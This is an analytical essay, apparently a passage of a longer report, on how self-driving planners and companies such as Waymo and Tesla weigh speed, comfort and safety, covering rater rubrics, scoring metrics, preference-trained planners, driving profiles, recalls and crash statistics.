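| Method | Learns from the crowd's answers | Agreement with the crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed priority order | No | 80.9% |
| Fixed order with tuned thresholds | Thresholds only | 81.8% |
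| Random forest | Yes | 82.3% |
| Logistic regression | Yes | 79.1% |

Each method's result varied by about two points depending on how the researchers split the data, so the gaps are too small to rank the methods. But a hand-written order of priorities that was not fitted to the crowd's answers predicted them about as well as the models trained on those answers, and came within about three points of a typical annotator. This counts against the claim that comparisons capture what rules cannot.

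The rulebook was not entirely independent of the dataset. Chang and colleagues took some of their rules from earlier papers, including the one that introduced the Reasonable Crowd. One researcher, Tichakorn Wongpiromsarn, worked on both projects and on the original rulebook paper.

Chang and colleagues attribute much of the remaining disagreement to differences between people, and consider a perfect match unlikely. But a method could still score above 84%. If every pair split 84 to 16, the average annotator would score 84%, while a method that always picked the majority's favourite would score 100%. Some of the pairs the rulebook got wrong may therefore be ones where most people agreed and the rules missed something.

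More seriously, the test left out progress and comfort because of limitations in the dataset. Chang and colleagues argue that adding them would not have lowered the rulebook's accuracy, since they have the lowest priority. Their argument is reasonable for ties, but they assume that people also put progress and comfort last. An annotator who prefers a quick drive with slightly less clearance to a slow one with more will disagree with the rulebook whether or not it has a progress rule at the bottom. The test supports written rules on collisions, road position and clearance, but it gives little evidence of how much safety people would give up for speed or comfort.

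People who write rules instead of weights still have to choose the wording, which also affected the results. The rule about staying on the correct side of the road applied to the whole car. When Chang and colleagues applied it only to the car's centre, the rulebook's choice changed on 69 pairs and its accuracy fell by two points, more than the gap between the rulebook and the random forest.

### Priorities that change with the scene

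Chang and colleagues then chose a separate priority order for each scenario. They kept the safety-critical group at the top, which left 24 ways to arrange the other four. Agreement with the crowd rose from 81.0% to 86.0%, or to 85.1% if only neighbouring groups could swap.

They appear to have chosen each order using the same answers they scored it on. The best of 24 orders will fit some of the noise in those answers, so the gain on new pairs would probably be smaller. An exhaustive search also reached 86.0%, so even with the best order for every scenario, the rulebook's choice differed from the crowd's on 14% of pairs. Matching the crowd on those pairs would take different rules or thresholds, or a way to trade one group off against another.

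In one scenario, several pedestrians walk close to the car. The default rulebook ranks changing lanes above holding course because it puts clearance above predictability. Most annotators wanted the car to hold its course, since the pedestrians had caused the problem and an abrupt manoeuvre would not help. The new order for this scenario puts predictability first. Chang and colleagues suggest it would be better to distinguish violations the car causes from those others cause.

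The comparisons were useful here because they revealed a distinction that the rules lacked and a designer could add. Fitting the old rules more closely to the answers would have hidden the cause of the disagreement.

### How Waymo's raters score a trajectory

Ordinary driving contains few emergencies, so raters who watch random clips learn little about how a car behaves in one. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo built its dataset to solve this problem. In a trial on 6.4 million miles of driving logs, software selected 6,888 miles with unusual events, such as a cyclist losing control or debris in the road. Human reviewers kept about 30% of these, or 0.03% of the miles logged.

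The dataset contains 4,021 segments, each 20 seconds long. For each segment with ratings, a labeller watches the video and finds the moment when the critical event is first visible. A prediction model then generates up to 64 trajectories for the next five seconds. Software sorts them by driving decision, such as braking or changing lanes, and gives raters a varied selection, usually fewer than 12. The raters choose three, at least one of which must be good driving.

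The raters can move back and forth through the scene and compare each trajectory with what the other road users actually did. This makes collisions easier to spot, but it also gives the raters information the car did not have. They may rate a reckless trajectory too highly because it happened to turn out well, although the instructions tell them to penalise near misses and other unsafe conditions as well as collisions.

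Each trajectory starts with 10 points. Raters deduct 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for needless, sudden or overly cautious braking or for inefficient driving. They may deduct more when a trajectory has several faults. The table shows some scores before any extra deduction, counting each kind of fault once.

| Trajectory | Deductions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes needlessly | 1 | 9 |
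| Brakes needlessly and makes poor progress | 1 + 1 | 8 |
| Passes someone dangerously close | 2 | 8 |
| Reacts late and breaks a traffic law | 2 + 2 | 6 |
| Has every kind of fault | 2 + 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 | 2 |

The rubric is itself a set of weights, though Xu and colleagues call its scores preference labels. Needless braking and poor progress together lower the score as much as a safety fault does. The safety item covers both collisions and near misses, so by the written rule a trajectory whose only fault was a collision would score 8, above the minimum of 6 that Xu and colleagues set for a safe and feasible trajectory. Raters would surely object, and could deduct more if the car had also reacted late. The penalty for a crash then depends on the rater's discretion, which the rubric does not quantify.

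The deductions are also the same whatever the size of the fault, so a trajectory loses the same point for a slight hesitation as for a long one. The rubric has no separate item for comfort. The braking item covers part of it, but no item covers being thrown sideways in a bend.

A rater who only picked the best of three trajectories would not need these numbers, but her choice would not show whether the second-best was nearly as good or unacceptable. Waymo got that information by asking for numbers again, and those numbers depend on how the rubric trades one criterion against another.

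### The Rater Feedback Score

A new planner will rarely produce exactly one of the three rated trajectories, so Waymo needs a way to score the ones in between. The Rater Feedback Score does this by measuring how far the planner's trajectory is from each rated one after 3 seconds and after 5 seconds. It allows some error at each time:

- After 3 seconds, the trajectory may be up to 4 metres ahead or behind and 1 metre to the side.
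- After 5 seconds, it may be up to 7.2 metres ahead or behind and 1.8 metres to the side.

These tolerances apply at 11 m/s (about 40 km/h) and above. They shrink at lower speeds, down to half their size below 1.4 m/s. To compare the planner's trajectory with a rated one, software divides the forward error and the sideways error by their tolerances and takes the larger result, d. The score is then

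rating × 0.1^max(d − 1, 0)

A trajectory within the tolerances gets the full rating, and one outside them loses points quickly. The software keeps the best score from the three rated trajectories at each time, averages the scores for the two times, and raises any result below 4 to 4.

Suppose raters gave a trajectory 10, and a planner follows the same path but drives faster. After 3 seconds it is 4.8 metres ahead, so d = 1.2 and the score is 10 × 0.1^0.2 = 6.3. After 5 seconds it is 7 metres ahead, which is within the tolerance, so the score is 10. If neither of the other rated trajectories gives a better score, the planner scores the average of the two, 8.2.

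The tolerances are large compared with the gaps between road users. If the top-rated trajectory passes a cyclist with 80 centimetres to spare, a planner could hit the cyclist while staying within 1 metre of that trajectory. The collision would not change the score, which measures only distance from the rated trajectories.

The minimum score of 4 sets another exchange rate, between risk and needless braking. A planner gets 4 if it copies a trajectory rated 0, and also if it finds a sensible route far from all three rated ones. Suppose a planner can brake needlessly and score 9 for certain, or drive on and score either 10 or, with probability p, the minimum. Driving on scores 10 − 6p on average, so a planner that maximises its expected score will accept up to a one in six chance of the minimum to avoid braking needlessly.

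### Does the score measure good driving?

To validate the score, Xu and colleagues improved a simple planner in ways they expected to help in difficult scenes. Its score rose from 7.14 to 7.22 after training on the new dataset, then to 7.30 with more cameras, and then to 7.39 when the planner sampled several trajectories before answering. They also examined nine scenes and found that the scores made sense.

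The score moves in the expected direction in these results, but this does not mean that people would prefer the planner that scored 7.39 to the one that scored 7.14. To test that, raters would have to compare the two planners' own trajectories, especially in scenes where those trajectories fall between the rated ones.

Xu and colleagues also compared the Rater Feedback Score with average distance error, which measures how far a predicted trajectory lies from the recorded drive. The two were only weakly related across 19 planners submitted by outside teams. WayNet had one of the smallest distance errors, 2.8 metres, but a much lower Rater Feedback Score than most of the others. HMVLM had a larger distance error than many but ranked near the top on the Rater Feedback Score.

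One reason is that a scene can allow several good manoeuvres. If a lorry blocks the lane, the car may wait or pass it, but the recorded driver did only one. Distance error penalises the other choice, while the Rater Feedback Score can reward both if raters approved of them. Xu and colleagues conclude that distance error alone is not enough. That seems right for scenes of this kind, but a difference between two measures does not by itself show which is closer to what people want.

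A perfect score on this dataset would not settle how to trade journey time against safety in everyday driving. Raters judge five seconds of driving at a moment when something has already gone wrong. A planner can learn from their ratings to brake for a falling cyclist, but not how much longer a whole journey should take to make such moments rarer.

### Planners trained on human ratings

Several teams have used the ratings to train planners as well as to test them. Poutine, a 2025 planner built on a vision-language model (one that takes both images and text), used the Rater Feedback Score as its reward. Its training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation, generates a group of trajectories for the same scene and makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely. Waymo has published ratings only for the 479 validation segments, so outside teams have few human judgements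 to learn from.

Poutine scored 7.986 on Waymo's hidden test, while AutoVLA, a similar planner that used distance error as its reward, scored 7.556. Xu and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in the training data, the written reasoning the planners learned from, and the reinforcement learning. They say that reinforcement learning improved both planners but helped Poutine more, mainly because of Poutine's reward. HMVLM scored 7.736, higher than AutoVLA, without any reinforcement learning, which suggests that differences other than reinforcement learning matter a good deal.

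Poutine was also trained on the measure used to test it, which should raise its score but may not have made it drive better. The score compares each new trajectory with ones that raters had already judged, so nobody had to look at Poutine's own driving to score it.

TrajHF, another planner from 2025, was an attempt to learn people's driving preferences with the same algorithm. *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) groups TrajHF with methods that fine-tune a planner after it has learned to imitate human drivers. TrajHF's preferences come from human feedback, unlike those of several later planners whose names or descriptions also mention preferences.

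The scores on Waymo's test have since risen slightly. Seo and Joa (2026), in *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?*, list Poutine at 7.986, DriveMA-4B at 8.079 and their own system at 8.135. Their planner generates written reasoning before a trajectory, and a small controller sets how strongly that reasoning influences the trajectory. They trained the controller on 120 of Waymo's rated scenes. On 358 other scenes, it raised the score from 8.236 to 8.303, so most of the system's performance came from the planner they started with.

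An average of 8.135 is hard to interpret because very different planners could get it. One planner's typical trajectory might have one safety fault or two minor ones. Another planner might match a trajectory rated 10 in 69% of scenes and get the minimum of 4 in the other 31%. The difference would matter to a passenger, since the second planner does something that no rater approved of, or even considered, in nearly a third of difficult scenes.

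Seo and Joa also trained a version of the controller in a simulator, using distance from the recorded drive as the training signal. Collisions that were the car's fault fell from 13 to 7 in 300 scenes. The numbers are small and each scene ran only once, but the result is a reason not to dismiss distance error for training just because it agrees poorly with ratings.

### A vision-language model as the judge

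Human ratings are expensive, so some researchers have used a vision-language model to make the comparisons. *VL-DPO* (Xu, Jerfel and colleagues, 2026), a study mainly by Waymo researchers, used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The planner generates 12 trajectories for a scene. Gemini receives camera images from the past four seconds, the car's speed and route, and an overhead picture of each trajectory. It answers questions about the scene, nearby objects and possible dangers, then picks one trajectory.

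That choice produces 11 pairs, one for each trajectory that was not chosen. Direct preference optimisation then adjusts the planner to make the chosen trajectory more likely and the rest less likely. As with the simulated passengers, these pairs show which trajectory was preferred but not by how much.

Xu and colleagues compared several ways of training the planner, all scored against human ratings.

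| Training | Who supplied the judgements | Rater Feedback Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original planner | – | 7.29 |
| Gemini's pairs only | Gemini | 7.44 |
| Imitating the top-rated trajectory | People | 7.84 |
| Imitation plus pairs from human ratings | People | 8.01 |
| Imitation plus Gemini's pairs | People and Gemini | 8.16 |

The full method gained 0.87 points over the original planner, and imitating the trajectory that people rated highest accounts for 0.55 of this. With Gemini's pairs alone, the gain was only 0.15, and the distance error grew from just over 3 metres to 3.8. So the planner still depended heavily on human judgement, even though Gemini made all the comparisons in the final step.

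Gemini's pairs improved on imitation by 0.32 points, compared with 0.17 for the human pairs. Xu and colleagues suggest that this is because Gemini supplied up to 11 pairs per scene, while three rated trajectories yield only three. They also note that human ratings can be noisy. The test cannot separate these explanations, because the two judges compared different trajectories and produced different numbers of pairs. If both had judged the same three trajectories, the test would have shown which gave better answers.

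Gemini may not be the better judge. When Xu and colleagues used its choices without further training, the score was 7.30, compared with 7.23 for the planner's most probable trajectory. That is a small improvement for a judge that could choose from 12 candidates.

A judge of this kind also makes trade-offs between risk and delay that nobody has written down. In one example, a pedestrian has almost finished crossing the road outside a crosswalk. The original planner and the one trained by imitation both hold back, while the final planner drives on sooner, which is closer to what raters preferred. Gemini may have helped to correct excessive caution here. Finding out how much danger Gemini would accept to save a second would require giving it many pairs that differ only in risk and delay, as with a human rater.

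This planner's score of 8.16 can't be compared directly with the 8.135 for Seo and Joa's, because Xu and colleagues used Waymo's internal data and extra information about the road and other vehicles. They note that their results are not comparable with the public leaderboard. They too measured success by distance from trajectories that people had already rated, without asking anyone to judge the planner's new trajectories.

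### A formula as the judge

Some preference-tuned planners use no human or AI judge for their comparisons. DriveDPO (2025) trains on pairs of chosen and rejected trajectories, and its developers drew on rule-based safety scores and similarity to human driving. Chen and colleagues dropped the pairs and labelled single trajectories as desirable or undesirable instead. They argue that driving decisions rely more on relative preferences than on absolute scores. Yet they computed their labels from absolute scores, using a version of the NAVSIM benchmark's formula:

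R = 0.1 log(similarity to the human drive) + 0.5 log(no collision) + 0.5 log(on drivable area) + log((5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) / 12)

They considered only the quarter of trajectories closest to the human drive. Using thresholds they chose themselves, they labelled trajectories with R above −0.6 desirable and those below −1.0 undesirable, and used the ones in between as a reference. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation then made the desirable trajectories more likely and the undesirable ones less likely.

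The logarithms prevent good progress from making up for a collision, because the logarithm of a score near zero is a very large negative number. But the last term still contains NAVSIM's weights. A trajectory that fails the time-to-collision check, which means a near miss, but has otherwise perfect scores gets R = log(7/12) = −0.54. It therefore counts as desirable, a group Chen and colleagues describe as strictly safe. A near miss that is also uncomfortable gets log(5/12) = −0.88 and falls into the middle group.

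Fine-tuning raised the planner's NAVSIM score from 88.3 to 89.6, compared with 94.8 for the human drivers. Chen and colleagues also trained the planner directly on the reward during the same stage. They did not test that training by itself, so it is unclear how much the preference labels contributed. The formula and thresholds determined every label, with no human raters involved, so anyone who disagrees with how NAVSIM weighs speed, comfort and safety has the same reason to disagree with these preferences.

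Rao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration*, used a formula, the NAVSIM score, to look for trajectories better than the human one. For each recorded scene, they generated thousands of variants of the human trajectory by making it faster or slower or moving it to one side. They then simulated each variant against the recorded traffic and scored it. About half of the variants scored 100, and a third scored zero.

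After trajectories that failed safety or comfort checks were removed, 2.6 million remained in about 96,000 scenes. In 55% of these scenes, at least one of them scored higher than the human drive. Almost all of the points that low-scoring human drives lost under the weighted part of the formula were for progress, so in most cases the higher-scoring trajectory probably just got further in the same four seconds. The human driver may have had a good reason to go slower, which the formula has no term for.

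A planner called DriveSTA, which learned from these trajectories along with extra synthetic scenes, reached 95.6 and so beat the human drivers' 94.8.

| NAVSIM measure | Human drivers | DriveSTA |
|---|---|---|
| No collision | 100 | 99.3 |
| On drivable area | 100 | 99.1 |
| Time to collision | 100 | 97.4 |
| Progress | 87.5 | 93.4 |
| Comfort | 99.9 | 100 |
| Total | 94.8 | 95.6 |

DriveSTA's lead comes from progress, apart from a tenth of a point from comfort. If each collision reduces a scene's score to zero, DriveSTA causes a collision in about one of every 140 scenes, or roughly one every ten minutes of simulated driving. Some of these collisions would not happen on a road, because the recorded traffic cannot brake or swerve to avoid the car. Still, few passengers would accept this collision record in return for 7% more progress, but the formula ranks DriveSTA above the human driver.

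Rao and colleagues also turned the NAVSIM scores into comparisons. They used a Bradley–Terry-type objective to train the planner to rank the higher-scoring trajectory in each pair first. This lowered the planner's score by 0.34 points when it trained on recorded scenes alone and raised it by 0.26 when synthetic scenes were included. The small, inconsistent effect is unsurprising because the NAVSIM score decided every comparison, so the comparisons added no information about people's preferences.

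Optimising for the total score can also make the ride worse in ways the formula barely penalises. On a difficult test using NAVSIM's second version, adding the synthetic scenes raised the planner's total from 50.8 to 56.1. In the simulated continuations of those scenes, its score for extended comfort, which checks whether successive plans agree, fell from 70.6 to 32.3. A car that keeps changing its plan may feel jerky or indecisive to a passenger, but extended comfort contributes only 2 of the 16 points in the weighted average.

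## How cars on public roads settle the trade-off

Waymo's raters judged short trajectories on a screen, but cars that already carry passengers must trade speed against comfort and safety on every trip. Outsiders can see some of the result by watching how the cars drive, counting crashes, and reading what the companies tell customers and regulators. Tesla and Waymo have both publicly changed how their cars make this trade-off, in different ways.

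### Tesla's driving profiles

Tesla lets the customer choose a driving style. Its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) system, or FSD, steers, brakes and accelerates while a human driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. In 2021 Tesla added three profiles to a test version, Chill, Average and Assertive, which changed the car's following distance and acceleration, according to the news site Not a Tesla App. TechSpot's *Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta offers automated driving profiles* reports that the difference was hard to notice on quiet side roads in one early test.

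Version 14, released in October 2025, gave the profiles more influence over speed. The release notes, which Tesla Oracle's *Tesla FSD v14 comes with the laziest speed profile named 'Sloth'* (2025) reproduces, state that a more assertive profile has a higher maximum speed. They also introduced Sloth, the gentlest profile. Later that month Tesla added the fastest, Mad Max. The owner's manual, Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, now describes five:

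| Profile | How the car drives |
|---|---|
| Sloth | At or below the speed limit |
| Chill | In slower lanes, with minimal lane changes |
| Standard | At normal speed, matching the flow of traffic |
| Hurry | Faster, with more frequent lane changes |
| Mad Max | Faster than Hurry, with more frequent lane changes |

The car also uses posted speed limits, surrounding traffic, navigation data and records from other Teslas. The manual doesn't give a weight for any of these. Sloth is the only profile with a stated top speed.

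Each profile sets both speed and lane-change behaviour, so an owner cannot choose to drive fast but stay in her lane. Earlier versions let her adjust the maximum speed with a scroll wheel on the steering wheel. The scroll wheel now changes the profile instead, which one owner criticises in *Tesla's FSD no longer lets drivers set their own speed* (Larry's World).

Choosing a driving profile is much like making a comparison. An owner can drive to work in Chill one day and Hurry the next, then keep the one she prefers, without writing any weights. But she can only judge what she notices, and she will notice the time a faster profile saves but probably not the danger it adds. Jalopnik's *Tesla Deploys 'Mad Max' Mode, Immediately Triggers NHTSA Investigation* relays reports of cars on FSD driving at least 15 mph over the limit. Driving 20 miles at 80 mph instead of 65 saves about three and a half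 minutes and gives the car 51% more kinetic energy in a crash.

The default setting also matters, because some owners never change it. By January 2026 Tesla had made Sloth the default. Tesla North's *Tesla Is Making FSD Drive Slower on Purpose for New Owners* (2026) interprets this as a way to build new users' confidence.

In October 2025, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) asked Tesla for information about its Mad Max driver-assistance mode. The agency added that the person behind the wheel is "fully responsible" for obeying traffic laws, according to Reuters' *US agency asks Tesla about 'Mad Max' driver assistance mode* (2025). The driver is therefore answerable for how the car weighs speed, comfort and safety, but cannot see the details of that trade-off.

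That answer doesn't work for a robotaxi, because its passenger is not driving. Lambert (2026) reports in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* that in October 2026 NHTSA was reviewing a petition claiming that Tesla's Robotaxis speed in active school zones. The agency estimated the affected fleet at about 1,000 vehicles.

### The rolling stop

An earlier Tesla option let the car roll through some stop signs. Tesla released it to a limited group of testers in October 2020 and withdrew it in 2022. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which the company filed with NHTSA, lists seven conditions that all had to hold:

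- The owner had switched the feature on.
- The car was approaching a junction where every road has a stop sign.
- It was travelling below 5.6 mph.
- It detected no relevant moving cars nearby.
- It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists nearby.
- Visibility was sufficient.
- Every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop. Hand-written limits like these can replace weights. Tesla does not explain in the filing why it chose 5.6 mph.

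Tesla met NHTSA on 10 and 19 January 2022 to discuss the "rolling stop" feature, and the next day decided to recall 53,822 cars and disable it with a software update. Tesla's stated reason in the filing was that rolling through a stop sign "may increase the risk of collision". Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta "Rolling Stop" Functionality* calls the recall proactive, although the dates suggest the meetings prompted it.

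Insurance Journal (2022) reported that Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries linked to the feature, and that its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that "there were no safety issues". The absence of known crashes is weak evidence that the feature was safe. Rolling through a junction saves roughly two seconds, which justifies an added risk of death of only about one in 1.1 billion at the dollar values the US government assigns to time and life. If all 53,822 cars had rolled through ten junctions a day for a year, far more than they probably did, they would have made 196 million rolling stops. Even with no crashes in that many stops, the risk of a fatal crash could still be as high as one in 65 million per stop, about 17 times the level that the time saved would justify.

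NHTSA did not need to estimate that risk, because the law requires a full stop at a stop sign even when the junction is clear. This rule is a constraint, and a regulator can check whether a car obeys it without knowing anything about the planner.

The problem continued after Tesla removed the option. In February 2023 Tesla recalled 362,758 cars because FSD could behave unsafely around intersections, for example by not stopping completely, and did not always follow speed limits (Fortune, 2023). Reports of missed stop signs appeared again after Mad Max came out. A company can delete a feature with seven written conditions, but similar behaviour may come from parts of the software that can't be turned off separately.

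### Waymo's more assertive driving

Waymo changed how its cars drive across the fleet. In June 2025, SFist (2025), citing the *San Francisco Chronicle*, described Waymo robotaxis starting to roll at crosswalks before a pedestrian had quite finished crossing. Waymo confirmed the change that December. In *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, Bindley (2025) reports that Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive".

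Ludwick said Waymo needed this to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco, and that overly passive cars disrupt traffic. He gave the example of a delivery lorry blocking a lane. A driver should not cross a double yellow line, but should not obstruct traffic either. A human would go round the lorry, and Waymo's cars now do the same.

The people Bindley interviewed disagreed about the result, partly because not all of them were passengers. One passenger had avoided taking Waymos downtown after her car spent several minutes stuck behind a double-parked vehicle. She now takes them there, though some passes feel very close. A pedestrian was startled when a Waymo began accelerating as soon as he had walked past its front. If Waymo asked only passengers to compare the old driving style with the new, their answers would reflect the time saved but miss the effect on pedestrians like him.

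Another resident dislikes waiting behind a Waymo that makes a full stop on an empty street, but doesn't entirely trust the cars to judge when rolling through would be safe. (Waymo says it designs its cars to stop fully.) Raters' answers in Dandekar and colleagues' experiment also depended on this kind of trust.

### What the crash rates can show

Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers over 271.3 million miles driven without a human at the wheel, up to June 2026. These are the rates per million miles:

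| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, using the reports it must file with NHTSA. The human benchmark comes from police records of passenger-vehicle crashes in the same cities, excluding freeways, and is weighted toward the areas where Waymo drives most. Waymo also raises the human any-injury rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

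The figure for serious injuries is based on only about three Waymo crashes, but the benchmark predicts 58, so chance can't explain the gap. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a comparison of crash types, cites a study of insurance claims that also found substantial reductions.

A car can be safer than human drivers without striking the right balance between speed and safety. Suppose a more cautious Waymo would have had 0.60 injury crashes per million miles instead of 0.67. It would have had 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers instead of 82% fewer, but over 271.3 million miles that small difference amounts to about 19 crashes. To judge whether the more assertive driving was worthwhile, we would also need to know how much time it saved.

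The published totals give only a rough before-and-after comparison. Waymo reported an 82% reduction in injury crashes at about 170 million miles, and again at 271.3 million. If the human benchmark stayed constant, the reduction over the roughly 100 million miles in between was also about 82%. So injury crashes did not become noticeably more common as the new style spread. But the change had begun before the first total, and Waymo was also updating its software and growing at different rates in different cities.

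Assertive driving might even prevent some crashes. Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes involved one vehicle hitting another from behind. Waymo's rate for these crashes was only 48% lower than that of human drivers, compared with 96% lower for crashes between vehicles at intersections. If some of the rear-end crashes happened because a Waymo hesitated and the driver behind ran into it, less hesitation would help, but the totals don't show which vehicle hit the other.

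### Regulators and particular manoeuvres

Regulators have acted on specific behaviour by Waymo's cars despite the company's low crash rate. In December 2025, Waymo issued a recall because its cars had driven past stopped school buses that had their lights flashing. NHTSA opened a query into that recall in November 2026 because most of the reported incidents had happened after the date Waymo gave for fully deploying the corrected software, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

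Waymo had more trouble on freeways, where it began offering rides in late 2025. On 18 May 2026, seven of its cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the company paused freeway rides and recalled 3,871 vehicles. It resumed them in July after a software update, but recorded eleven more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

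On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned driverless Waymos from all the state's freeways. It called them "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering construction zones where people were working, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. It also cited a Waymo that tried to pass police cars holding back traffic. The ban lasts until Waymo shows that its fixes work, and the company has suspended freeway rides in its other markets too.

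On 30 November Rivers reported two Waymo recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One was for cars entering closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on a permanent fix. The other was for cars failing to stay stopped when police signalled by hand, which Waymo had already corrected.

Waymo said that the closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries. The DMV acted on the danger to workers without waiting for a collision or injury, which makes sense when a single mistake at freeway speed could kill several people. The 95% reduction in serious crashes is weak evidence against this concern because the human benchmark excludes freeways. But the ban also means that passengers on longer trips must now spend more time on surface streets.

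California has also made it easier to penalise individual manoeuvres. When police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn in September 2025, they had no driver to cite. Rules that the DMV adopted in April 2026 let police cite the company instead. The rules also let the DMV restrict particular kinds of driving (Freedom Bunker, *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide*, 2026).

### Inferring a planner from its driving

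A car may enter a construction zone because it failed to recognise the zone, which is a fault in perception, or because it recognised the zone but gave priority to something else, which is a fault in the trade-off. Freedom Bunker quotes Waymo's June recall filing as giving both explanations, joined by "and/or", and describing the second as "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". Someone watching from the roadside could not tell which fault had occurred. Tesla's cameras can read stop signs but may still miss one, so Jalopnik is wrong to infer from that ability that a car that runs a stop sign must be choosing to break the law.

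Even when the trade-off does explain a car's behaviour, several designs could produce it. Waymo's engineers might have got its cars to cross a double yellow line to pass a delivery lorry by reducing the penalty for crossing, or by writing an exception with conditions, as Tesla did for stop signs. They might also have trained the planner on human drivers who go round, or on the preferences of raters who favoured passing.

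Researchers could learn something about how a car makes this trade-off by watching it closely. If it always waits 20 seconds before it passes another vehicle, it probably follows a fixed rule. If it waits longer when oncoming traffic is closer, it is trading delay against clearance, and researchers could estimate from many such passes how much delay it accepts for extra clearance. To convert clearance into crash risk, they would need the probabilities that the planner calculated. They would still not know whether an engineer set the trade-off or a program learned it from comparisons.

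The companies' own statements reveal little about how they settled the trade-off. Tesla does not explain in its manual how it set its five profiles, or whether it used customers' ratings. In Bindley's article, Ludwick explains why Waymo wanted more assertive cars, but gives no weights and does not mention rider feedback. Waymo's rated dataset does not establish that the planner in its robotaxis learned from such ratings.
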